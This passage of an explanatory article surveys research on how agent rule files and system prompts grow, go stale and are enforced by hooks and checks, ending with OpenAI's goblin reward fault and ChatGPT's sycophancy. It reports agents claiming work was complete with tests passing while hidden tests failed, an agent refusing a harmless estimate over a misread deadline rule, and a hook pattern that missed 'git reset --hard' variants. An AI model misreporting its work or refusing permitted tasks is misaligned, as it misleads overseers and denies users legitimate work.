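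A year later, someone wonders whether the shop still needs the line. They can't find out by removing one line at a time, because some rules overlap, like the two about refunds. To be certain, they would have to test every combination of rules. A prompt with n rules has 2^n combinations, which is about 550 billion for the median file's 39 rules.

Someone who knows why a rule was added can decide whether to delete it with roughly one check, such as whether a payment tool still accepts duplicates. Anyone else has to do much more work. As people forget the reason or leave the company, the rule stays. In practice, no team needs certainty before deleting a rule, and many would accept some risk to get a shorter prompt.

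If this explanation is right, a rule should become less likely to be deleted as it ages. Chakrabarti measures age in commits to the file and assumes that a constant fraction of the remembered reasons disappears at each commit. The chance that somebody deletes a rule at age a, if it has lasted that long, is then

h(a) = s × e^(−ba)

where s is the chance that the rule is surplus and b is the rate of forgetting. The best fit has s = 0.072 and b = 0.222. Each commit multiplies the chance by e^(−0.222), or 0.80, so it halves every 3.1 commits. A new rule has a 5.8% chance of deletion at the next commit, 0.8% at the tenth and less than 0.1% at the twentieth.

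To last for ever, a rule has to survive every commit. The probability of that is the endless product

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) × …

Products like this often shrink to zero, which would mean that somebody deletes every rule eventually. This one doesn't, because the deletion chances fall so quickly that they add up to a finite total. They form a geometric series whose sum is

s × e^(−b) / (1 − e^(−b)) = 0.072 × 0.801 / 0.199 = 0.29

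The product is close to e^(−0.29), or about 75%, when the individual chances are small. Multiplying out the actual terms gives 74.5%, so under this model about three quarters of all rules are permanent.

Suppose a team adds six rules per commit, which is close to what the net figure of 4.7 implies. After 100 commits it has added 600 rules. Its file still holds the 447 that will never be deleted, plus a few recent ones that will be. The next 100 commits add another 447 permanent rules. Now suppose a second team adds rules at the same rate but deletes each one with a constant 3% chance per commit, whatever its age. An average rule then lasts 33 commits. Because this team keeps deleting old rules, its file levels off at about 200 rules, and it already has 190 after 100 commits.

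The 74.5% figure is less certain than the argument behind it, because it depends on how fast the chance of deletion falls. A simpler estimate that pools all the repositories puts the decline at only about 4% per commit instead of 20%. Starting from the same 5.8%, that slower decline would leave about a quarter of rules in place forever. The model also excludes rewrites, which removed twice as many instructions as individual deletions did. By the end of the record, about half of the 247,694 instructions had been removed. "Never deleted" therefore means that nobody would ever remove that rule individually, and many such rules will go when someone clears out the whole file.

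### Four other explanations, and one that remains open

Forgetting is not the only possible reason for the pattern, and Chakrabarti tested four others.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the data show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules go out of date | People delete old rules more often than new ones | They delete old rules less often |
| The file moves on to new topics | Old rules lose relevance, whoever wrote them | Authors delete their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people do |
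| Bad rules go early and good ones stay | A curve for a mixture of fragile and sturdy rules fits best | That curve fits worse than a constant chance of deletion |
| People have a fixed amount of time for tidying | The number of deletions stays flat as the file grows | Deletions rise with file size, though less than in proportion, and old rules are still safer among files of similar size |

The result about authors is the most direct evidence for forgetting, since a rule's author is most likely to remember why it was added. But authors may also feel freer to delete their own work. When Chakrabarti compared an author's rules with other people's rules in the same section of the same file at the same commit, the ratio fell to 1.16.

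The case against "bad rules go early" is the weakest of the four. Under a second way of combining the repositories, the mixture curve fits fairly close to as well as the forgetting curve, scoring 0.54 against 0.66, where 1 is a perfect fit. Chakrabarti also fitted no curve for a simple possibility, in which one new rule in four is a mistake, people catch a fifth of the remaining mistakes at each commit, and the other rules are sound. The chance of deletion would then start at 5% and fall by 16% to 20% per commit, and 75% of the rules would stay for ever. This nearly matches the curve in the data without any forgetting, and the permanent rules are the ones worth keeping. The repository histories can't easily distinguish the two explanations, because they don't show whether an old rule still does anything.

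### Recording the reason beside each rule

Unlike the histories, an experiment can give some maintainers the reasons and withhold them from others. Chakrabarti built such an experiment from IFEval, a set of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly four paragraphs. The experiment hides the requirements. One model, the executor, writes a response under the current prompt. The program checks it against two randomly chosen requirements and returns only a vague complaint, such as "the response has the wrong number of sentences". Another model, the maintainer, then adds or deletes rules in the prompt. Each round uses a new maintainer, which knows about earlier rounds only from the prompt.

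In one version, the maintainer could attach a comment to each rule. Later maintainers read these comments, but the executor did not receive them. After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, prompts without comments had grown to an average of 6.6 rules, 211.3% more than IFEval's lists, which average 2.2. Prompts with comments ended with an average of 2.2 rules, 1.4% more than IFEval's lists.

Prompts with and without comments both met only 44.0% of the hidden requirements, compared with 85.6% for IFEval's own instructions and 22.2% for an empty prompt. The comments kept prompts to the right length by stopping the maintainers from accumulating failed guesses, but the maintainers never learned the tasks well, so the prompts still lacked much of the right content. The maintainer and executor were both Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. When Chakrabarti kept the same executor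 but used the larger Claude Opus 5 as maintainer, prompts without comments still grew to nearly seven times the reference length, so a more capable maintainer evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself. Adding comments with Opus 5 improved the share of requirements met by about eight percentage points.

The content of the comments mattered. In a shorter test, maintainers who read comments from unrelated tasks cut their prompts just as far as those who read real ones, but the share of requirements they met was about five percentage points lower. They seem to have deleted more freely without knowing what to delete. The successful comments also followed a strict form. Each included a quotation of the failure, a guess about the requirement, the evidence that would refute the guess, and the guesses that earlier rounds had ruled out. Free-form notes lost 99.4% of the benefit. That result comes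 from a single run on 64 tasks, but it suggests that a comment like "added after the double refund in March" would do little to help somebody delete the rule safely later. A more useful comment would add "delete if the payment tool rejects repeated claims".

The simulated tasks are much easier to learn from than real work because their requirements never change and nearly every round produces a failure. In the shop, the same evidence might take months to collect. Chakrabarti ran a more realistic test on 11 rule files from public repositories, using a model to reconstruct the reason for each rule from the project's history. A maintainer that saw these reasons deleted 17.1% of the rules, while one that didn't deleted 6.0%. Coding agents then followed 44.2% of the relevant instructions in the files pruned with reasons and 37.6% in the files pruned without them.

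The original files in the same test averaged 111 instructions, and the projects' own rewrites had cut them to 27. The judges scored only instructions that survived the rewrite, and agents followed 42.1% of them with the long files but 37.5% with the short ones. With 11 files, this difference may be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that cutting a file automatically makes agents follow the remaining instructions better.

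Only 0.9% of instructions in the repositories' rule files contain a phrase that introduces a reason, such as "because" or "so that". Files that had ever contained such a phrase had a third fewer rewrites than others of similar size and age, though teams that explain their rules are probably also more careful in other ways.

### Out-of-date rules that nobody corrects

Agents could in principle maintain their own rule files, since they read them at the start of every session and often find errors in them. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do by default in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. They found three real projects whose rule files still gave the old location of something that had moved. One file gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. After the moves, people had edited the three files 2, 13 and 4 times without correcting the outdated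 line.

The researchers planted small bugs in the projects and asked two Claude models to fix them, with the outdated line in the rule file left as it was, corrected, or removed. No agent edited the rule file in any of the 732 runs. That total overstates how often they had reason to, since the outdated line was present in only 244 runs and agents acted on it in 133 of those. Nobody had asked them to maintain documentation, either. Still, agents mentioned the problem in their final message in only 21 of the 133 runs, and they never suggested correcting the line.

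The bugs were fixed in nearly every run, so a team that looked only at results would not have noticed a problem. But in 19 of 40 runs with the outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 first checked its repair with a command that ran no tests, and the software reported the command as successful. Sonnet also needed about two extra tool calls per task. Correcting the outdated line saved those calls, but deleting it did not, because the agent then had to work out how to run the tests. Removing old rules is therefore not always the best way to tidy a file, and whoever does it needs to know what each rule was for.

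Programmers call this sort of problem technical debt, meaning that a shortcut saves time now but creates extra work for everyone who works on the software later. Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, searched 93,142 program files for comments, such as "TODO", in which developers admit to such debt. In a sample of 998 comments, 66 were about prompts, more than about any other topic specific to language models. One reads "TODO Fix cases where this makes the prompt too long". The files date from January 2024 and belong to applications built on language models, so they are weak evidence about today's rule files. Dingler argues that such counts miss most of the problem because, without a test that a prompt has to pass, developers can't see that it has got worse and so can't admit to the debt. The outdated test command is a good example of this unnoticed debt.

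### How many of the added rules are patches

None of the growth figures separates rules added in response to a failure from rules that describe the project. Many of the rules are clearly descriptions. About 76% of the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues sampled explain how to test the software, and 68% describe its architecture.

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines why people edit rules. It covers 1,540 rule changes from projects built with AI code editors and identifies the reason for 511 of them. Of those 511, more than half either extended the rules to new parts of the project or supplied background information. Only 32 (6.3%) corrected something the AI had done wrong, and nine removed rules that were no longer needed.

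When the same researchers surveyed 99 developers, 78% named correcting AI errors as a reason for changing their rules, and nearly half said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake. Cai and colleagues attribute the gap between the survey and the repository data to memory, since developers remember an annoying failure better than a routine update. A simpler explanation is that the survey counts developers, while the repository data counts changes. Respondents could tick several answers, so a developer who makes one correction in every sixteen edits would truthfully tick that box, even though corrections would make up only about 6% of the changes in the repositories. Corrections may also be common among the 1,029 changes whose reasons nobody could determine, because people fixing something in a hurry tend to write poor commit messages.

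Of the 32 corrections, 22 added a new rule, seven changed an existing one and three deleted one. Cai and colleagues conclude that developers respond to AI errors by adding prohibitions. Their conclusion matches what many people describe, but the evidence is partly circular, because they counted a change as a correction if it introduced a negative rule such as "Do NOT". The sample is also very small.

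About a fifth of the changes (296 of 1,540) were deletions, which is some evidence that developers also prune their rules. Rules about security and performance rarely changed, but most of the changes to them were deletions. Cai and colleagues think that instructions like "write secure code" are too vague for a model to follow, and that developers give up on them and use testing tools instead.

Projects' average compliance with 160 rules rose from 49% in the commits just before somebody added or changed a rule to 72% in the commits just after. Compliance was highest, at 76%, in the commit that contained the rule change, and had slipped to about 65% four or five commits later. Developers may have fixed the code by hand at the same time, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the rules. The 160 rules were also all ones that a simple script could check, such as where to put a file, so a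 team could use a script for rules like these instead.

Of the 322 additions among the 511 explained changes, 22 are corrections, or about one in fifteen. The survey suggests that the true share could be much higher. All these studies cover coding agents in public repositories, where most users are programmers who can read and change the file. A support agent's system prompt is usually private, and more of it may be written in response to complaints. To measure how many rules begin as patches and what happens to them afterwards, a study would have to record both failures and rules in the same setup.

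## Whether added rules prevent failures: one agent setup followed for six weeks

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), independent researcher Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged 118 failures of his own agents, how he responded to each, and whether the same kind of failure came back. He then replayed five of the failures with and without their fixes.

The agents work in a private repository of text files and small scripts for his job applications, language study and deadlines. Three tools edit it: Claude Code, Google's Antigravity, and a background agent on a server. All of them load the same rule file, AGENTS.md, and can load 11 other instruction files, called skills, when a task needs them. Code enforces some of the rules. A hook inspects every shell command and can block it, and 17 checks run before each commit. His policy was to add a written rule or a check whenever an agent made a mistake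 that might recur. Each addition needed his approval, but he had no routine for removing old ones.

He responded to 23 failures with a written rule, to 38 with executable code such as a hook or script, and to 57 by correcting the affected document. The corrections, nearly half the log, did nothing to prevent a repeat, so a failure that recurred after one of them is not evidence about whether rules or code work.

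### What came back

| Kind of failure | Logged | Came back | Did not | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out-of-date documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Fault in the agent software or its provider | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Synchronisation between machines | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Broken rule | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
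| Exposed secret or private data | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Malformed output or crash | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 14 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 118 | 39 | 8 | 71 |

Of the 47 failures with a known outcome, 39 (83%) came back. The true rate is probably lower, because a failure counted as recurring as soon as it came back, but counted as not recurring only after at least seven days without a recurrence. Of the 71 failures with unknown outcomes, 53 had a fix less than a week old when the record ended, and the other 18 left no evidence either way. If none of the 71 came back, the overall rate would be 33%, and if all of them did, it would be 93%. The table groups failures by kind, not by fix, so it can't show whether the 23 written rules did worse than the 38 pieces of code.

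Two audits on 14 October, the day before the record ended, account for 35 of the 48 cases of out-of-date documentation. The other 13 match the number of known recurrences, so it looks as if every earlier case came back in some form. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi responded to these with code for one pattern at a time. He added a check for files that have to change together on 24 September, added checks for wrong counts of skills and scripts on 3 October, and dealt with references to retired scripts on 9 October. Each check stopped the pattern it covered, but a different one appeared within one to nine days. Structural fixes, like written rules, can therefore miss a failure that takes a new form.

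A model can look for problems that nobody has written a check for, but it misses many of them. In a test with 47 known out-of-date statements, a single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half on average, and three audits together found 30. Nine audits by three models all missed the same 12. At least 93% of what each audit reported was correct, so the audits were a useful supplement to the checks, but they missed too much to replace them.

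### Rule text before and after a size cap

AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to 3,543 in the first two weeks. On 18 September Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check that limits its size. The file shrank to 1,927 words by the end of that day and to 1,435 by the end of the study.

The total instruction text, including skills and rule files in subfolders, kept growing. It started at 4,921 words and peaked at 17,366 four days after the cap, partly because rules had moved out of AGENTS.md into files without a limit. He then merged and shortened rules by hand, which cut the total to 11,877 words. Three weeks later it was back up to 15,122.

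Moving rules into skills still helps because agents load a skill only when a task calls for it. Growth also slowed, from about 690 words a day before the peak to about 155 a day after the clean-up. Most of the new text probably wasn't instruction patches. The total rose by about 10,200 words over the six weeks, so the 23 written rules would have had to average more than 440 words each to account for it. Descriptions of workflows are a likelier source, which fits the public repositories, where many rules describe the project.

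### Five failures replayed with and without their fixes

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested five fixes in his counterfactual replays. For each one, he made two copies of the repository as it stood just before the fix, then added only the fix to one copy. Both copies had the same neutral commit message, so the history didn't show which one had the fix. He gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times in each copy. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

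Only one failure returned. When the agent had to add a new skill, it left wrong skill counts elsewhere in the documentation in all three runs without the check. With the check, the software rejected the first commit and printed the faulty lines and the correct number. The agent then corrected every count in the two runs it completed, but it declined to do the third.

Three failures didn't occur in either copy. The agent never quoted a decision that a later log entry had reversed, never put an em-dash in a cover letter, and never wiped uncommitted notes with a destructive command in git, the program that stores the repository's history. The fifth case concerned inflated time estimates for a quick job, but the agent declined the task in all six runs. One of the skills contained an instruction to stop before non-essential work when a deadline was close. The copies held old deadlines, but the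 agent read the date from the computer's clock, so the deadlines looked imminent.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that lessons can remain in place after the failures that prompted them have stopped. But on Sonnet 5.5, only the reversed-decision case removed a written rule and then gave the agent a task where the rule mattered. In the em-dash case, both copies contained a written ban, so the replay tested only the check that backed it up, and the ban itself may have kept em dashes out of the letters. In the git case, no run attempted the dangerous command, so the hook never had to block anything. Teams install a hook like that for the rare run that goes wrong, so six good runs are a poor reason to remove it.

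Even the reversed decision rests on weak evidence, since a failure that happens one time in five would be absent from three runs about half the time. The main replay also didn't use Claude Opus models or Antigravity, where the original failures had occurred. The failures may have been absent because the model was better, because they were rare from the start, or because the rebuilt task lacked whatever had triggered them.

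In further tests on older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the estimation task instead of declining it. The written rule gave one to five minutes as the normal time for such jobs and required the agent to report the real time if its estimate was badly off. The model's estimate was at least double the real time in two of three runs without the rule and in two of three with it. The em-dash check worked better. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote an em-dash in one letter, the check rejected the commit and the agent removed the em-dash.

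The study also unintentionally includes a written rule that apparently worked. The deadline instruction that spoiled the estimation replay was only text, and Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 followed it in all six of their estimation runs. No run left the instruction out for comparison, but a model is very unlikely to refuse a harmless request for an estimate without some such reason. Newer models may follow written rules more reliably than Sonnet 4.5 did. Following this rule made them refuse work they should have done, because the rule depended on a wrong date.

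### What the code checks cost

Some of the 118 failures came from the fixes themselves. The hook that inspects shell commands searches for forbidden text, so it blocked a harmless edit whose commit message quoted a forbidden command. The same false alarm happened again weeks later.

The hook also had gaps. It looked for "reset --hard" directly after "git", so it missed any version of the command with an option in between. A scanner for private data missed a personal identifier that an agent had deleted from a file and then written into the log entry about the deletion, which the scanner didn't check. In 74 recorded sessions, the hook blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite shared history, though nobody knows how many of these would have done any damage.

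The worst side effect came from a timer. Agents on the laptop had been editing out-of-date copies, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set the laptop to fetch changes in the background every few minutes. The timer kept running while agents worked, and it set aside and restored their uncommitted edits 197 times, sometimes causing conflicts in the middle of a session. He fixed this by adding more code to pause the timer when an agent is active, a small example of the extra coupling that Cook warns about.

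### Whether rule files help in larger studies

Most larger studies measure whether the agent completes its task, not whether a particular failure stops. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues ran four coding agents on 438 programming tasks with and without rule files. Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 2 points on the other. Files written by the projects' own developers, which existed for only one set, raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could be due to chance. Costs rose by about 20%.

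The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the cost. So an instruction can reliably change what an agent does without improving the result.

By contrast, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that a rule file saved time. Over 124 small code changes, the median run took 70 seconds with the file and 99 without it, and the median output was 17% shorter. They chose changes of at most 100 lines and projects whose files described the code's structure, where a short guide is probably most useful. They looked through 50 results for obvious failures but didn't otherwise measure whether the code was correct. The median total of text processed, including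 input, was almost unchanged, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, seven sets of rules and tested each on 58 bug-fixing tasks of medium difficulty. The agent solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules. It solved 63.8% with rules chosen by experts and the same share with rule files drawn at random from GitHub. It did slightly better with rules for the wrong kind of programming than with rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having instructions makes the model more careful, whatever their content.

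Random rules may have matched expert ones because neither had much effect. None of the seven sets was significantly better than no rules, so the evidence for an improvement is that all seven scored higher. But the researchers compared all seven with the same single run of the tasks without rules. If that run scored low by chance, every set would look good by comparison. In their next experiment, they ran the 58 tasks three times without rules and got an average of 60.3%. Two of the seven sets scored above that average, one matched it and four scored below it.

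The content of the rules clearly mattered in a test of more recent agents. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested four agents on small programming tasks with no rule file, with a 278-word rule file, or with a neutral file of the same length. Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 99.0% of the hidden tests with no file and 100% with the neutral one, but only 67.7% with the rules. One rule was to add idempotency keys, the same protection against duplicates that the kettle shop's engineers built into their payment tool. Another was to do exactly what the task asked, and these tasks hadn't asked for such keys. Codex added them anyway, while the other three agents kept to the task and scored about the same as they did without the rules.

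In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but it failed more than half of the hidden ones. The 11 steps come from only four small projects, and Dhuri wrote the hidden tests on the view that the task should take priority over the rules when they conflict. Someone who wanted idempotency keys everywhere might have preferred what Codex did. Even so, a rule that made sense for one payment system caused failures when it applied to everything.

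Rules can also be wrong from the start. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) examines rules that agents wrote for themselves after practice tasks, and traces the harm to a few kinds of useful-sounding advice. In a simulated set of phone apps, the harmful rules instructed the agent to submit an answer at the end of every task, including tasks that expected none. The model that wrote them was told only whether each attempt had passed or failed, and it guessed at the reason. When it could see which tests had failed, it wrote no such rules.

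### Whether prohibitions work better

Many instruction patches are prohibitions, and Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that prohibitions help. They took 18 expert rules, removed one at a time, and reran 35 tasks. The success rate fell by more than five points when they removed any one of three rules, all prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and rose by more than five points when they removed any one of four others, all positive instructions such as "follow code style". The remaining 11 rules, including two prohibitions, made little difference.

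The evidence for this pattern is weak. The pattern disappears if the threshold for a meaningful change is ten points instead of five. Only the rule about refactoring had a statistically significant effect on its own, and it would not remain significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. The ban on installing new software appeared to help in this experiment, but it was among the worst rules in another, where the researchers applied each rule alone to 17 tasks that the agent normally solved. The ban had four failures, when about two would be expected by chance.

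The kind of prohibition matters too. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. Agents sometimes complied when a rule added a step, such as disclosing that an AI had written the code. When the rules required them to refuse the task or hand it over to a person, none did. They opened the policy file in only 3.5% of the runs that left them to find it, but even when the prohibition was quoted to them word for word, three of the four never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused at most 10% of the time. A rule to refuse conflicts directly with the user's request, while one like "Do not refactor unrelated code" does not. A ban on duplicate refunds would conflict with the request only if the customer was asking for a second payment.

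### Written rules compared with checks

Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, compared giving an agent a rule file to read with also enforcing the rules through code. The ContextCov program turns the sentences of a rule file into automated checks. Some intercept forbidden commands, and others inspect the finished code or its structure. In 300 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2, 67.0% of the results broke no rule when the agent only had the file to read, compared with 88.3% when the checks were running. The agent also solved slightly more tasks with the checks, 57.3% compared with 53.0%, so they don't seem to have hindered it overall.

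The comparison favours the checks in two ways. ContextCov scored compliance with the same checks that had given the agent its feedback, so if the program misread a rule, an agent that followed the misreading was counted as compliant. The agent with checks also had up to five rounds to correct itself, while the agent with only the file had none, so some of the gain may come from the extra tries. Sharma did test a second model as a critic with the same five rounds, and reports only 50.3% compliance. That figure may be a mix-up, because the paper gives exactly the same numbers (151 clean results of 300, and 1.01 violations on average) for the critic's own verdict on those results.

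People reviewed 384 of the violations that ContextCov had flagged in existing code and found that about one in six was also a false alarm. ContextCov is designed to interpret vague rules strictly, so "use pnpm" blocks every competing tool in every folder. Tasks also take longer with it, averaging 422 seconds compared with 328 for the agent that only read the file.

Dhuri tested something closer to a security boundary, such as a web address that the agent was not supposed to use. A filter in front of the service blocked forbidden requests. With the filter on, agents tried to cross in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rule file and twice with it, and the filter stopped every request. In 60 runs with the neutral file and no filter, agents crossed four times. These results are good evidence for the filter, but they don't test the rule file, because an error in Dhuri's script meant that agents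 with the rules never ran without the filter for most of the boundaries. The agents' usual permission prompts were also switched off.

### When more rules mean less compliance

On benchmarks, models generally follow instructions less well as the number of instructions increases. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules for a single answer, such as words to include or the number of paragraphs. With 80 or more rules, no model produced an answer that obeyed all of them, however the list was formatted.

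*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) seems to contradict this. In 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, McMillan tested a rule that every new or changed function must begin with the comment "// @tracked", using rule files of different lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed it in 60% of functions when the file had 25 lines, 65% at 100 lines, 68% at 250 and 64% at 500. These differences are consistent with chance. Moving the rule elsewhere in the file made no detectable difference, and neither did adding a second file that forbade comments inside functions.

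Arithmetic explains part of the conflict. Suppose a model obeys each rule 95% of the time, and its lapses are independent. It will then obey every rule in about 60% of its answers when there are ten rules (0.95 to the power of 10), and in less than 2% when there are 80. The share of perfect answers falls even though no rule has become harder to follow. That share is the right measure when a single lapse is serious, but it can't show that adding the eightieth rule made the model less likely to obey the first.

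Models do follow individual rules less reliably when the list is very long. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews this research, including IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. At 500 words, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them. Kutomanov also tested GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, on simple rules for swapping one word for another. The model followed about 37 of these rules at once with 95% accuracy.

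The rest of the conflict comes from what the experiments added. In the benchmarks, every new rule applies to the same answer, whereas McMillan added ordinary project information, most of which had no bearing on the comment. Real rule files are usually more like McMillan's, because few of their rules apply at once. The rule about refunds, for example, doesn't apply when a customer asks about opening hours. That may also be why Zhang and colleagues saw stable success rates from 0 to 50 rules, although they counted solved tasks, not obeyed rules. Anthropic's warning about long files could still hold beyond 500 lines, or for files where many rules apply at once.

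How a team measures compliance can greatly change the result. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which a model was given ten instructions at once. A second model acting as judge passed 65.7% of the answers, while a program passed 21.3%. A company that asks a model whether its support agent followed the rules could greatly overestimate compliance.

McMillan's more worrying result is how often the agent broke one trivial rule in a short file. Compliance varied with the task, from 71% when the agent built a new page to 45% when it reorganised an existing one. Within a session, the odds that it would obey fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function it wrote. In sessions where it broke the rule, it typically first did so at the fourth function. McMillan noticed this decline only after looking at the data, so the finding needs replicating, but shortening the file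 would not prevent the decline. McMillan instead recommends hooks that repeat the rule during the session, backed by checks on the finished code. In a 2026 experiment by Mittal, also in Kutomanov's review, restating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%, which gives some support for repeating the rule.

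## Faults that came from training: OpenAI's goblins and sycophancy

Sometimes a developer's training teaches a model unwanted behaviour, and an operator who rents that model can only suppress it with added rules or checks. OpenAI has described two such faults. Several of its models kept mentioning goblins, and in April 2025 ChatGPT began to flatter its users and encourage bad decisions. Both times, OpenAI edited a prompt as a quick repair. By then it knew why the models mentioned goblins, but it did not yet know what had caused the flattery.

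### A reward for creature metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the problem to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare, and OpenAI did not find the rise especially alarming.

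A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often, and a second analysis found that goblin mentions were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

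The prompt could explain some of this, but not why mentions of goblins increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. One reward signal was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. With help from Codex, researchers compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

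A reward with no bias would do that in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21 (16 out of 21), and a fair coin flipped 21 times lands heads at least 16 times in only about 1 of 75 tries. The bias is therefore probably real, but OpenAI doesn't say how large it is. It also doesn't report training a model without the reward, which would have shown directly how many of the goblins came from the reward.

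### How the habit escaped the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions came from conversations without it. During training, the mention rate rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Nerdy answers could still account for the other two-thirds of mentions if their rate was much higher to begin with. For example, if training tripled both rates, the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins might rise from 3% to 9%, and the share of ordinary answers from 0.04% to 0.12%.

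Reusing the model's output made the problem worse. After reinforcement learning, some of the model's answers are reused for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. An answer that scored well for being playful may also mention a goblin, and the next model learns to imitate both. If a developer reused 200,000 answers and one in a hundred mentioned a goblin, the next model would be trained on 2,000 goblin answers as examples of good writing. If those examples no longer included the Nerdy prompt, nothing would link the goblins to that personality. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

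OpenAI doesn't separate spread within reinforcement learning from spread through reused answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins under one system prompt at a time, then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under the training prompt and 50.5% under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, mentions were 61.9 percentage points more common under that prompt than under the others, so the habit was mostly confined to it.

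They propose that a model has a default persona, roughly the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training that changes this default spreads widely, while training under a prompt far from the default stays local. Across 120 trained models and four behaviours, the behaviour tended to stay better contained when the training prompt was further from the default, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

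The order of training mattered too. In one test, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to do so under a special prompt. The gap between the special prompt and the others was only 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 when they skipped the first step. OpenAI may have done something similar by accident, if goblin answers written for Nerdy became general training examples for a model that then went through Nerdy training. Reusing those answers would then be a large part of the explanation. But the comparison is only suggestive, because Zhao and colleagues used examples that always included the word, a much cruder signal than a reward that slightly favors it.

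### The ban in Codex

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the researchers found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. It never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed at once, and OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them.

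Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes a line that appears twice in Codex's instructions. The line forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other creature unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

The goblin ban looks like a typical instruction patch, but by OpenAI's account it hid nothing, because the researchers had already found the reward responsible. That account is the company's own, and it doesn't date the ban or the change to the reward. Still, the cause was unknown between November and the analysis of GPT-5.4, and the only goblin rule OpenAI mentions came later. Nobody found the cause in those months because a rare and slightly funny word didn't seem worth investigating. This counts against the general claim that patches hide causes, or at least shows that a cause can stay hidden without a patch.

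People outside OpenAI learned of the problem from the ban. Gizmodo spotted the line before OpenAI explained it and could only guess at its purpose. It considered whether the line was there to detect attacks, but doubted it. Nobody could have inferred from the line alone that a reward signal was the cause. OpenAI then published the reason, along with a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines removed. Few patches come with both. Anyone with Codex can use the command to count goblins with and without the ban, although OpenAI gives no such count.

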